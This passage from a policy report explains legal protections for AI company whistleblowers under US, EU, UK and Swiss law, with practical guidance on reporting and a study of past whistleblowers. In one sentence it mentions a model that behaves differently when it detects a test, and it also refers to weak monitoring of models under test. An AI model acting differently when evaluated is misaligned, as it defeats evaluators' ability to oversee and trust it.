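The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" makes protection depend on what the company did about the danger. Suppose an evaluator sees the result of the weapons test on Monday and calls a federal agency on Tuesday. The company has had little time to respond, so she may have no failure to report. If she waits, her managers may tell her that another team is handling the danger, and she may have no way to check. The two employees who warned OpenAI about monitoring would have a stronger case, because executives told them the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible.

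The wording gives the company a chance to fix the danger and discourages employees from sending the government every alarming test result. But Congress could achieve both aims more directly by protecting reports of the danger itself, as New York and SB 53 do, and adding New York's rule about notifying the employer first, along with its exceptions. Workers would then know what they had to do before contacting an agency.

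The bill needs two changes to account for state law. The first part of its "AI violation" definition covers only federal law, so a breach of California's SB 53 would not qualify unless it also broke a federal rule or involved a substantial and specific danger. The bill also has no clause preserving workers' rights under state law. Copying the one-sentence clause in Sarbanes-Oxley would prevent an argument that the federal law had replaced the stronger parts of New York's law.

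Evaluators qualify only if an employer pays them. Sayidali and colleagues object that this excludes unpaid academics and independent red-teamers, who may find dangers that employees miss. An amendment could cover anyone who tests a model with the company's permission, and could treat it as retaliation if the company revokes a tester's access because of a finding. Testers without permission are harder to include, because some people who claim to be testing a system are attacking it. Congress could still protect these testers' reports to the government without giving them a right to keep their accounts.

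AI companies pay staff partly in equity, so the size of a back pay award depends on whether the court counts it. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and she is out of work for six months. Double back pay would be about $557,000 if the court counted the equity and about $279,000 if it counted only cash. Neither figure includes vested shares that the company might cancel or stop her from selling. The ban on discrimination "in any other manner" might cover those acts, but Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court could treat the value of private shares as speculative. They propose a sentence that expressly makes cancelling equity a form of retaliation. It should probably also cover exclusion from share sales, since OpenAI threatened both in 2024.

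Congress could also add an equivalent of the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which penalises companies for contracts that silence staff. The sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act blame restrictive severance agreements and NDAs for discouraging disclosures to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

### The position in December 2026

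The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is not law. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, shows no action on the Senate bill since it was referred to committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists an amendment from the two senators, SA 6115, which is probably this one. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means that senators had not rejected it and could still vote on it later.

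Negotiators released the agreed defence bill on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes it as a product of the version the committee reported on 16 June and the one the House passed on 22 July. The amendment came eight days after the committee reported its version, so it could reach the agreed text only through the House bill or if the negotiators added it. The committee's announcement does not mention whistleblowers, and whether the protections survived is unconfirmed. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also deals with water projects and forests, so the protections would not be out of place in it. But AI staff should assume they have no new federal protection until it is confirmed in a signed law.

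If the text did not survive, the sponsors will have to start again. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Several broader AI bills are also under discussion. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one of them, a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that became known as the Great American AI Act. Sayidali and colleagues report that it includes whistleblower protections and list it among the proposals that protect reports based on a reasonable belief, cover both internal and external reports, and bar forced arbitration. They consider Grassley's bill the strongest. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years. If its wording displaced SB 53's employment provisions, staff could lose the anonymous channel and its monthly updates unless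 Congress replaced them.

The FRONTIER Act began as a smaller bill drawn from that draft. As Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported in July, it proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the new version with two bolder proposals:

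| Bill | Sponsors | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent evaluators, no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | A licence before each release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards |

All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The comparison does not mention whistleblower protections in any of them, so it gives no basis for treating them as substitutes for Grassley's bill.

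Federal AI safety bills could still help whistleblowers indirectly. Section 1102.5 protects reports of federal violations, so each new federal safety duty would widen what a California employee can report. If the SAFE AI Act set a standard for monitoring models during tests, an employee who saw the company ignore it could report a violation without proving that the danger was substantial. Staff could also talk to the government evaluators, who would already understand the model. But most of that bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

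More outsiders are gaining access to findings. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Some of these auditors will see evidence of serious danger, and their legal protection will depend on who pays them and where they work.

### How broad the protection should be

Critics have a strong case that SB 53 is too narrow. The danger it protects people for reporting is so extreme that most employees will never see an example, and the law excludes many of those who might. An earlier, broader California bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

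SB 53's defenders can answer that it added protection where there was none. Before 2026, a California evaluator who found that a model could help kill thousands of people might have had no law to cite, while someone reporting discrimination or fraud already had one. The veto of SB 1047, which had many other controversial parts, also suggests that a modest bill was more likely to become law. This explains why legislators accepted the limits, but it does not justify all of them. The law could protect every employee and contractor of a frontier developer without expanding what they may report, so that protection no longer depended on the job titles the company chose. Of the possible improvements to SB 53, this one would probably do the most good with the fewest drawbacks.

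Lowering the threshold is more contentious. Grassley's bill sets a low one, and employers have reasonable worries about it. The bill's definition of AI includes any set of machine-learning techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". It excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, but a small retailer with scheduling software might still be unsure whether the bill applies. An underperforming employee could also write an alarming memo shortly before a bad performance review, then call any discipline retaliation. Because the employer would need clear and convincing evidence for its defense, it might settle a claim it would probably win.

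The test of a "substantial and specific" danger partly addresses this problem. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used it for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. That experience comes mainly from government workers, who are harder to dismiss than most private employees, so it is an imperfect guide for companies. New York is a closer comparison because private employers there have been subject to a similar test since 2022. AI companies have continued to hire in the state. Employers can also protect themselves by recording performance problems when they occur instead of after a complaint.

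A broad law could also encourage people to hand over dangerous information. Under the bill, an employee could bring the weapons test to any member of Congress, whose office may have no secure way to store it. The bill protects only "lawful" reports, which excludes illegal leaks of classified material, but many hazardous details are not classified. Congress could reduce this risk by naming an agency that can receive such details securely, while still letting employees tell legislators that the danger exists.

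## What European Union and United Kingdom law protects

EU law protects some workers who go to the press, which none of the main US laws clearly does. It also covers contractors and job applicants, and makes employers justify any punishment that follows a report. But it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, so a worker needs to know which rules apply to an AI system and from what date. UK law protects fewer kinds of worker, but it also covers reports of dangers that break no rule.

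### The Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each EU country must write into its own law. In a hypothetical case, a freelance evaluator in Paris tests models for the French subsidiary of a US developer and discovers that the company left a failed security test out of the documents it prepared for regulators.

The Directive covers her because she learned of the breach through her work. It would also cover an employee, a shareholder, a board member, a trainee, a supplier's staff, a former worker, or an applicant who found out during recruitment. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of her report. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers the breach. She doesn't need proof, and she can report a breach that hasn't happened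 yet but is very likely to. The breach can also be at another organisation she deals with through work, so an AI company's employee could report a customer.

An employee can start by reporting inside the company. Private firms with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, though they don't have to open it to freelancers. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so a subsidiary with 30 staff may not need one. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and have someone impartial follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do, and why.

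She can also go straight to a public authority. EU countries must encourage people to report internally first where that would work and carries no risk of retaliation, but she doesn't have to. The authority has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six months in justified cases.

The Directive protects an employee who publishes after she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action by the three-month deadline. An internal report alone does not meet this condition. She can publish without waiting if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that going to the authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because evidence might disappear. Three months is a long wait when a release is close, so these exceptions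 may matter more to AI staff than the ordinary route.

Suppose the company ends her contract early. The Directive lists this as a form of retaliation, along with dismissal, a bad reference, blacklisting and financial loss. Financial loss should cover cancelled equity, though the list doesn't mention shares. In court, she has to show that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the detriment was retaliation unless the company proves it had duly justified grounds. In California, she would first have to show that the report contributed to the decision.

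Her NDA doesn't prevent any of this. She isn't liable for a disclosure if she had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal the breach, even if it contained trade secrets and even if she made it publicly under the rules above. No contract, including a forced arbitration clause, can waive or limit these rights. But she could still be prosecuted if she committed a crime to get the evidence, such as hacking into a server, and the immunity doesn't cover files the report didn't need.

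Much depends on national law. Each country decides whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports, but a person who reports anonymously keeps the Directive's protection if the employer later identifies them. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to whistleblowing under the AI Act, write that every EU country had adopted a whistleblowing law by July 2025. They also cite a 2024 report in which the European Commission found that several countries needed to improve their rules on what people may report and on retaliation.

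### How breaches of the AI Act came under the Directive

The Directive protects reports only in listed areas of EU law, and the list predates the AI Act. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, and amendments to the Act that summer did not change it.

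Before that date, a report about AI had to fall within one of the older areas to be protected. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a law firm's memo, lists product safety, consumer protection, personal data and information security as the most likely. An employee who reported that a chatbot was leaking health details was protected, but one who reported that a developer had skipped an evaluation required by the Act might not have been. AIWI argued that the whole Act was already covered because it is a product safety law, but the Commission warned that protection would not automatically apply before August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

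Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be slow in adding the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. An employee in one of those countries could argue that Article 87 binds her employer directly because it is part of an EU regulation, but she might have to prove it in court. It would be safer for her to show that her report also fits an area those laws already cover.

### When a skipped assessment is a breach

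Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation the European Union adopted on 8 July postponed it to 2 December 2027. A bank that starts scoring loan applicants today without this assessment has not broken Article 27, and an employee who reports the bank may have no protection under the Act.

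| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Not to use banned practices, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm | Anyone who supplies or uses the system | 2 February 2025 |
| To document general-purpose models and, for the most advanced, manage systemic risks | Model developers | 2 August 2025 for new models; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
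| To assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private firms that use high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| To meet the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Mainly manufacturers | 2 August 2028 |

Even after December 2027, older systems will be exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. The bank could therefore avoid Article 27 by putting its system into service in November 2027 and not significantly changing its design. The amending regulation's preamble suggests that new copies of an older product would also be exempt. Older systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

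Once the duty applies, an employee can report a falsified assessment as well as a missing one. If the bank copied an assessment from another product and changed the name, the employee would not have to show that the copy technically fails to count as an assessment, because the Directive covers both attempts to conceal a breach and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule.

Until then, she should check whether the bank has done a data protection impact assessment. EU law already requires one when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, as automated loan scoring usually does. If the bank hasn't done one, she can report that now, because the Directive has always covered data protection.

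The bank's case would go to a national authority. National authorities supervise most organisations that only use somebody else's AI system. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

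The AI Office launched a reporting tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or to a system the Office supervises, can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. They get a secure inbox where they can answer questions and follow the report's progress. The Office also has a complaints tool, which Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says is not anonymous. An employee who uses it by mistake could reveal her identity.

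The EU AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the tool, so its praise is not fully independent. It also acknowledges that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

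The Commission also invites people to use the tool to report activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, whether or not they break the AI Act. The law does not protect all of these reports, so someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may get a useful answer but have no claim if her employer finds out and dismisses her. The Directive gives people who report breaches to an EU body the same protection as those who report them to a national authority.

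The Commission's page doesn't say how many reports the tool has received or what happened to them. The AI Office can now act on them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office sent its first formal questions to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. But its capacity is limited. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people, so a report that names the test, the date and the document to ask for will save its staff a lot of work.

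### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, as the chapter's chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

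Measure 8.3 of the chapter asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. One example it gives, quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2025), is to inform workers of the whistleblower policy every year and make it readily available, for instance on the company's website. According to a summary by the security association ASIS International, other examples are giving staff enough independence to assess risks without bias and having internal reporting channels that people use and where reports get an appropriate response.

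The Code's example on retaliation is broader than the Directive in one way, because the worker doesn't have to identify a breach. In the example, a company does not punish workers for giving authorities information about systemic risks from its models, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. This would help an evaluator whose company has a dangerous model but has broken no rules.

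But these are only examples, so a company can sign the Code without adopting all of them. Google had no full published policy in January 2026, which does not necessarily conflict with the Code, since a company can make its policy available to staff without publishing it. The Code gives a dismissed worker no right to sue, but an employee of a signatory can still quote Measure 8.3 to managers, who may not want to explain to the AI Office why they ignored it.

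### Harms that break no EU rule

The Directive does not protect people who report or publicly disclose a harm that neither breaks an EU rule nor defeats the purpose of one. Even the exception that allows public disclosure of an imminent danger requires a breach.

The AI Act narrows the gap for the most extreme dangers. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An evaluator who finds that a released model helps novices build weapons, and that the company has done nothing about it, can therefore probably report a breach. A chatbot that makes adults emotionally dependent is much harder to report as a breach. The employee would have to argue that it exploits vulnerable people in a way the Act bans, or that the company misled consumers.

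Protection is also uncertain for staff who raise concerns about unreleased models. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). If staff warn about poor monitoring of a model under test, as two did at OpenAI, their employer might therefore dispute whether the Act applied.

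More surprisingly, the Directive's list leaves out equality law. An employee who reports that hiring software marks down disabled applicants may therefore have to rely on data protection law until the AI Act's rules for such systems begin in December 2027.

Some countries go further than the Directive. France protects people who report a threat or harm to the general interest, and Ireland protects people who report that someone's health or safety is in danger. Neither requires the report to concern a breach of law. The evaluator in Paris may therefore have more protection than the EU minimum. Ireland's law is relevant because many US AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

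### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The UK left the EU before countries had to implement the Directive, and relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the main employment statute. A worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest and that the information tends to show at least one of the following:

- a criminal offence
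- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to any individual's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment (added in April 2026)
- deliberate concealment of any of these

The health and safety category is the most useful for AI staff because it requires neither a breach of law nor a minimum number of victims. A researcher who can show that a lawful companion chatbot has worsened some users' psychosis has a good argument for protection in London but might have none in San Francisco.

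She may have more difficulty with a danger that is grave but improbable. The Act covers harm that has happened, is happening or is "likely", which an appeal tribunal, in a case about legal obligations, read as "more probable than not". An evaluator who thinks there is a 2% chance that terrorists will use a model to make a weapon should therefore explain why the model already endangers people, for instance because it is public and its safeguards don't work. She should also include her evidence, because a tribunal may not protect an allegation made without supporting facts.

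The conditions are stricter for reports made further from the employer. Reasonable belief is enough for a report to the employer. Parliament has also approved a list of "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, for particular subjects, such as the Information Commissioner for data protection and Ofcom for online safety. A worker who reports to one must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit. Members of Parliament are on the list for any subject that one of the other bodies covers.

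The UK has no general AI regulator to put on the list of prescribed persons, and in 2025 the list did not include the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. A report to the institute would therefore have to meet the conditions for wider disclosure, which also apply to reports to the press. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. Normally she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes this last condition if the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious. Adding the institute to the list would be a simple reform that directs technical reports to people who can understand them.

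The Act covers employees, agency workers and many freelancers, but generally leaves out volunteers, people genuinely in business for themselves, and job applicants outside the health service. An unpaid academic who tests a model would probably have no protection. The Act also doesn't require most private employers to have a reporting channel or to answer a report by any deadline.

Under UK law, a dismissed employee wins automatically if the report was the only or main reason for the dismissal. This is harder to show than under the Directive, because an employer may persuade the tribunal that something else mattered more. For lesser punishments, the report need only have materially influenced the employer's decision. Compensation has no cap, employees need no minimum length of service, and any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void.

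An employee who wants a tribunal to keep her contract running until the full hearing must apply within seven days after the dismissal. The time limit for the claim itself has traditionally been three months. The Employment Rights Act 2025, which also added the sexual harassment category, extends this to six months, but the government planned to make that change no earlier than October 2026. Workers should therefore check which limit applies to them.

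MPs and peers have also proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower, though this reform has not got as far. The office could set standards for employers and help whistleblowers. It might be especially useful for AI, where workers often can't tell which regulator is responsible, but it would need its own technical staff.

### Working for a US company in London or Zurich

Several US AI companies have research offices in both cities. An employee who works in London is protected by the UK Act even if her employer is American and her contract says Californian law governs it. The Act also covers reports about breaches of foreign law, so she could tell her manager that the company is breaking the EU's AI Act and still be protected.

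If she takes the same report to the AI Office in Brussels, she must meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosure, because the Office is not a prescribed person. She should tell her employer first unless she fears retaliation or a cover-up. The EU's ban on retaliation normally won't protect her, but Koivula and Koch believe it covers people outside the EU who have an EU employment contract, so she should check whether her employer is, for example, an Irish subsidiary.

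The employee in Zurich is in a weaker position. Switzerland is not in the EU and has no whistleblower law for private companies, because its parliament rejected a proposal in 2020. If a court finds that her dismissal was abusive, it can award her at most six months' pay and can't reinstate her. Swiss courts generally expect her to go to her employer first, then to an authority, and to the public only as a last resort.

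She should also be careful with the AI Office's tool, even though it is open to people outside the EU. Swiss criminal law forbids passing business secrets to foreign authorities, and the test results she wants to report might count as business secrets. She needs advice from a Swiss lawyer before she sends anything.

Both employees can also report to the SEC if the company has misled investors. AIWI notes that 20% of the SEC's whistleblower rewards in 2021 went to people outside the United States. But a US appeals court held in 2014 that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not protect an employee who worked abroad, so someone in London or Zurich might qualify for a reward but have no US claim if the company fires them for reporting.

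## How to take a concern outside the company

A worker who knows what the law protects still has to decide whether to report outside the company, and to whom. She should settle six questions, roughly in this order, before she sends anything:

1. Is the danger serious, and is her evidence first-hand?
2. Has she tried the internal route, or is it unsafe or too slow?
3. Which law covers the report?
4. What does an independent lawyer advise?
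5. Who should receive the report?
6. Should she give her name?

In the invented benefits chatbot example, an evaluator knows that the company told the city the chatbot's error rate was 5% for all users, when second-language speakers were getting wrong answers to 12% of their questions. Suppose she reported this through the internal channel two months ago, and the company has neither corrected the figure nor given her a reason.

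### Checking the concern

The evaluator ran the tests and read the report sent to the city, so she can describe both firsthand. If a colleague told her that the sales manager changed the figure on purpose, she can include that too, but she should label it as secondhand, because one wrong accusation could make an investigator doubt her test results.

The seriousness of a danger can be hard to judge, especially for someone who sees only one part of a large project. An engineer who finds that a model behaves differently when it detects a test may not know whether this is common or alarming. AIWI set up its Third Opinion service for this situation. She asks a question anonymously, she and AIWI choose suitable experts, and AIWI passes on their answers through an encrypted tool. If the answers reassure her, she can decide not to take the concern further. However, experts who can't see the details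 can answer only in general terms.

In most of the AI and technology cases that AIWI has collected, people raised the concern internally first and went outside after that failed. An internal report is often the fastest way to get a problem fixed, and some laws, such as New York's, normally require one before a report to a public body. A worker can reasonably skip the internal report if she would be reporting to the person she is accusing, if someone might destroy the evidence, or if the release is only days away. If she reports internally, she should decide in advance how long to wait. Two months is long enough in the chatbot case, because more people may lose benefits every month.

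### Legal advice and other help

The evaluator should check the law before she decides whom to tell. Misleading a city about a product it pays for probably breaks some law, so if she works in California, she can report it to a government agency and be protected. Someone who has found a danger that breaks no law has fewer options, but those options aren't limited to New York's law and SB 53. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

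She also needs her own lawyer, and AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* recommends talking to one before taking action. Her conversations with the lawyer about legal advice are normally privileged, so the company can't force either of them to reveal what they said. The lawyer can also consult technical experts under the same privilege. According to AIWI, legal fees in retaliation cases are commonly $20,000 to $200,000, but the first consultation can be free.

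AIWI lists three organisations that offer free legal advice and grants to AI whistleblowers: LASST, Psst and The Signals Network. All three will talk to people who have not yet reported anything and don't want to give their names. LASST covers only legal costs in US cases about AI safety. The other two work internationally and can also help with living expenses, security and mental health care.

Psst runs an online deposit box for people inside technology companies and government. According to Psst's *Safe*, a worker who deposits information can ask to hear from a lawyer immediately or only if someone else raises a similar concern. Psst's lawyers look for matches by company and area of work. Psst says they then contact each person separately, and neither learns who the other is unless they decide to work together.

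Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, told TIME that this addresses a "first mover problem", in which several insiders share a concern but nobody wants to be the first to speak. TIME also reported that a lawyer holds the key that decrypts the deposits, so an opponent could sue to get it, and that people who eventually speak out may still face retaliation. Waiting for a match is a poor choice when the danger is urgent, because the warning may go unread until it is too late.

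The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* lists legal, psychological, security, media, financial and job-search help. The organisation judges each case separately, so nobody can count on its support in advance. It also doesn't represent anyone until they have signed an agreement, so a worker should ask whether legal privilege applies before telling the whole story. It received 556 requests in 2025, 268% more than in 2024. Its *Whistleblowers & AI* reports that technology and AI made up 11% of the cases the organisation supported that year.

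The National Whistleblower Center helps whistleblowers in any industry find a lawyer, and campaigns for stronger protection and for rewards. Whistleblower Network News' *Get Help* says the centre reviews requests before referring them. The centre may suit someone with a fraud case better than someone worried about a model's behaviour, whose lawyer will need technical help.

### Handling the evidence

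The safest evidence is usually the worker's own record of what she did and saw. The evaluator can write down when she ran the tests, whom she told, what they replied and when she learned of the figure in the company's report. She should date each note when she writes it and leave out confidential material as far as possible. Her lawyer can advise her on where to keep the notes.

She should get advice before copying any company document. US courts tend to ask whether the copying was reasonable, which depends on how she came across the document, how much she took and whom she gave it to. Giving her lawyer two pages that reached her in her ordinary work is much easier to defend than downloading a project folder. Even if she proves retaliation, she may lose reinstatement and some back pay if the company shows that it would have dismissed her for the copying alone. The organisations on AIWI's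 list also won't support disclosing illegally obtained information.

An employee often doesn't need the document itself. If she gives an investigator its title, its date and the system that holds it, the investigator can demand it from the company. She shouldn't delete anything, since that could look like an attempt to hide evidence.

Even accidental access can get an employee into trouble. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, says she opened an executive's email by mistake because of an IT error and reported it within minutes, according to Koch. An employee who comes across a document she shouldn't have should stop reading, note what happened and ask her lawyer how to report it.

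The report should leave out personal data and dangerous technical details that the recipient doesn't need. The evaluator can give the number of wrong answers without including claimants' questions, which may mention illnesses or debts.

Work devices are unsafe for all of this. Psst warns that an employer may log visits to Psst's website, and that work apps on a personal phone can also reveal what someone is doing. In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, Halgand-Mishra, who directs The Signals Network, advises against discussing a disclosure with a chatbot because it is unclear what happens to the conversation. She acknowledges that several whistleblowers found her organization because ChatGPT recommended it. AI staff face a further problem because the chatbot may belong to their employer.

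### Choosing a recipient

| Recipient | What it can do | Protection for the worker | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator, such as the SEC | Demand documents, penalise the company, sometimes pay a reward | Good if she reports a violation of a law with its own whistleblower protection; weak for lawful dangers | Control over timing; she may hear nothing for years |
| State attorney general | Investigate and sue under state law, including SB 53 in California | Good in California for suspected violations; only certain safety staff for catastrophic dangers | Control over whether and when to sue; often any chance of a reward |
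| Legislator | Question executives in public, press agencies to act, change the law | Depends on the law and the subject | Control over publicity; a quick fix, since a legislator can't order one |
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, evaluate models, fine developers | Good for breaches of the AI Act if EU law covers her | Control over the investigation; outside the EU, perhaps any claim if the company dismisses her |
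| Journalist | Tell the public, including the people at risk | Not clear under the main US laws; conditional in the EU and UK | Control over the story, the legal exemption for trade secrets, possibly her job |

The evaluator could also report to the city, which, as the customer, can demand the correct figures and stop paying. The official who bought the chatbot may be embarrassed by the news, so an office that investigates fraud would be a better place to report. The evaluator's lawyer can check whether a report to that office is protected.

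Legislators are more useful when no agency has clear responsibility, or when the company won't answer questions. Koch reports that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents involving its agents. In that situation, an insider may be the only person who can tell legislators what to ask for. A congressional office may have few technical staff, so a one-page summary that explains who is in danger will help more than 40 pages of test results.

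If a harm is lawful and no authority has the power to stop it, a journalist may be the only realistic choice. Psst can help find one. It looks for a reporter who specialises in the subject, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Before the worker reveals anything, she and the reporter should agree on the terms, including how the story will describe her, because in a small team even a job title may identify her.

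Outside evaluators understand the technology better than most officials, but telling them is risky unless it is part of the worker's job. In the OpenAI case, the alleged recipient of confidential information was a third-party AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The main US laws may not protect a report to such an organisation.

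When the choice between an authority and the press is close, it is usually better to start with the authority, because the worker can still go to the press if the authority does nothing, but she can't withdraw a published story.

### Named or anonymous

Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove. If the company dismisses the evaluator, it can say that it didn't know about her report. An anonymous report may also receive less attention, because the recipient can't tell whether she works at the company. The Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard has designed a system for Psst that is meant to let a worker prove who employs her while revealing as little else as possible.

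A confidential report is often a good compromise. The authority knows the employee's name but promises to keep it from the company as far as the law allows. Alternatively, her lawyer can submit the report and pass on questions, so that even the authority doesn't know who she is. The SEC requires people who report anonymously to have a lawyer if they want to be eligible for a reward.

Some people choose to be named because the public then notices if the company punishes them. This is risky and can't be undone, whereas a worker who stays anonymous at first can still give her name later.

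### Thirty past whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined what happened to people who had made these choices. They randomly selected 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower organisation. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy, and 73% occurred in the United States.

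The researchers used interviews, news stories and academic articles to fill in 58 fields for each case, covering the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the report and the motives. Where the sources were unclear about some cases, the study gives a range or a minimum. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the study puts the retaliation rate at 57–67%.

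| Result | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| First report made internally | 50% |
| Last report made externally | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjustly dismissed | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career harmed | 43–57% |
| Career helped | 17–30% |

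People often had more than one motive, so someone with a grudge could also be acting on principle. Many had to overcome a fear of retaliation (43–83%), social pressure (47–77%) or doubt that anyone would act on the report (40–83%). Four people sought anonymity, and two were later exposed.

The choice of cases affects nearly all of these figures. Someone who reports a fault, sees the company fix it and keeps her job rarely becomes famous, so the real rates of retaliation and career damage are probably lower. If an internal report solves the problem, outsiders may never hear of it, which partly explains why so many of the cases ended with an external report. Anonymous whistleblowers are also less likely to appear on a list of notable people. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they have no cases in which a report failed or nobody reported the wrongdoing, so they can't show how those cases differ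 from the ones they studied.

The finding on motives warrants similar caution. Whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as principled, although the researchers compared several accounts of each case. Beri also built the dataset himself. But the finding is consistent with an earlier study of 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies. Their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though they could earn large rewards. Half of them also reported stress-related health problems, which is a good reason to arrange psychological support early.

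Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI companies:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation, and ideally look for it without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection when someone threatens violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform.
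6. Secure the office's computers so that nobody can steal whistleblowers' names.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust by showing that it works, for example with endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Add an advice service that helps people judge whether they have reasonable cause to report.

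The case studies support some of these better than others. Doubt that anyone would act was a common deterrent, which is a good argument for the seventh and ninth. There is much less evidence about anonymity, which only four people sought, or about rewards, because only four people used a legal process that could have paid one.

### The dispute over rewards

The case for rewards therefore rests mostly on other evidence. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that payment makes people more likely to report wrongdoing, and the success of the SEC's reward programme. AI staff may have more to lose than most whistleblowers because they are highly paid and many people in the industry know each other.

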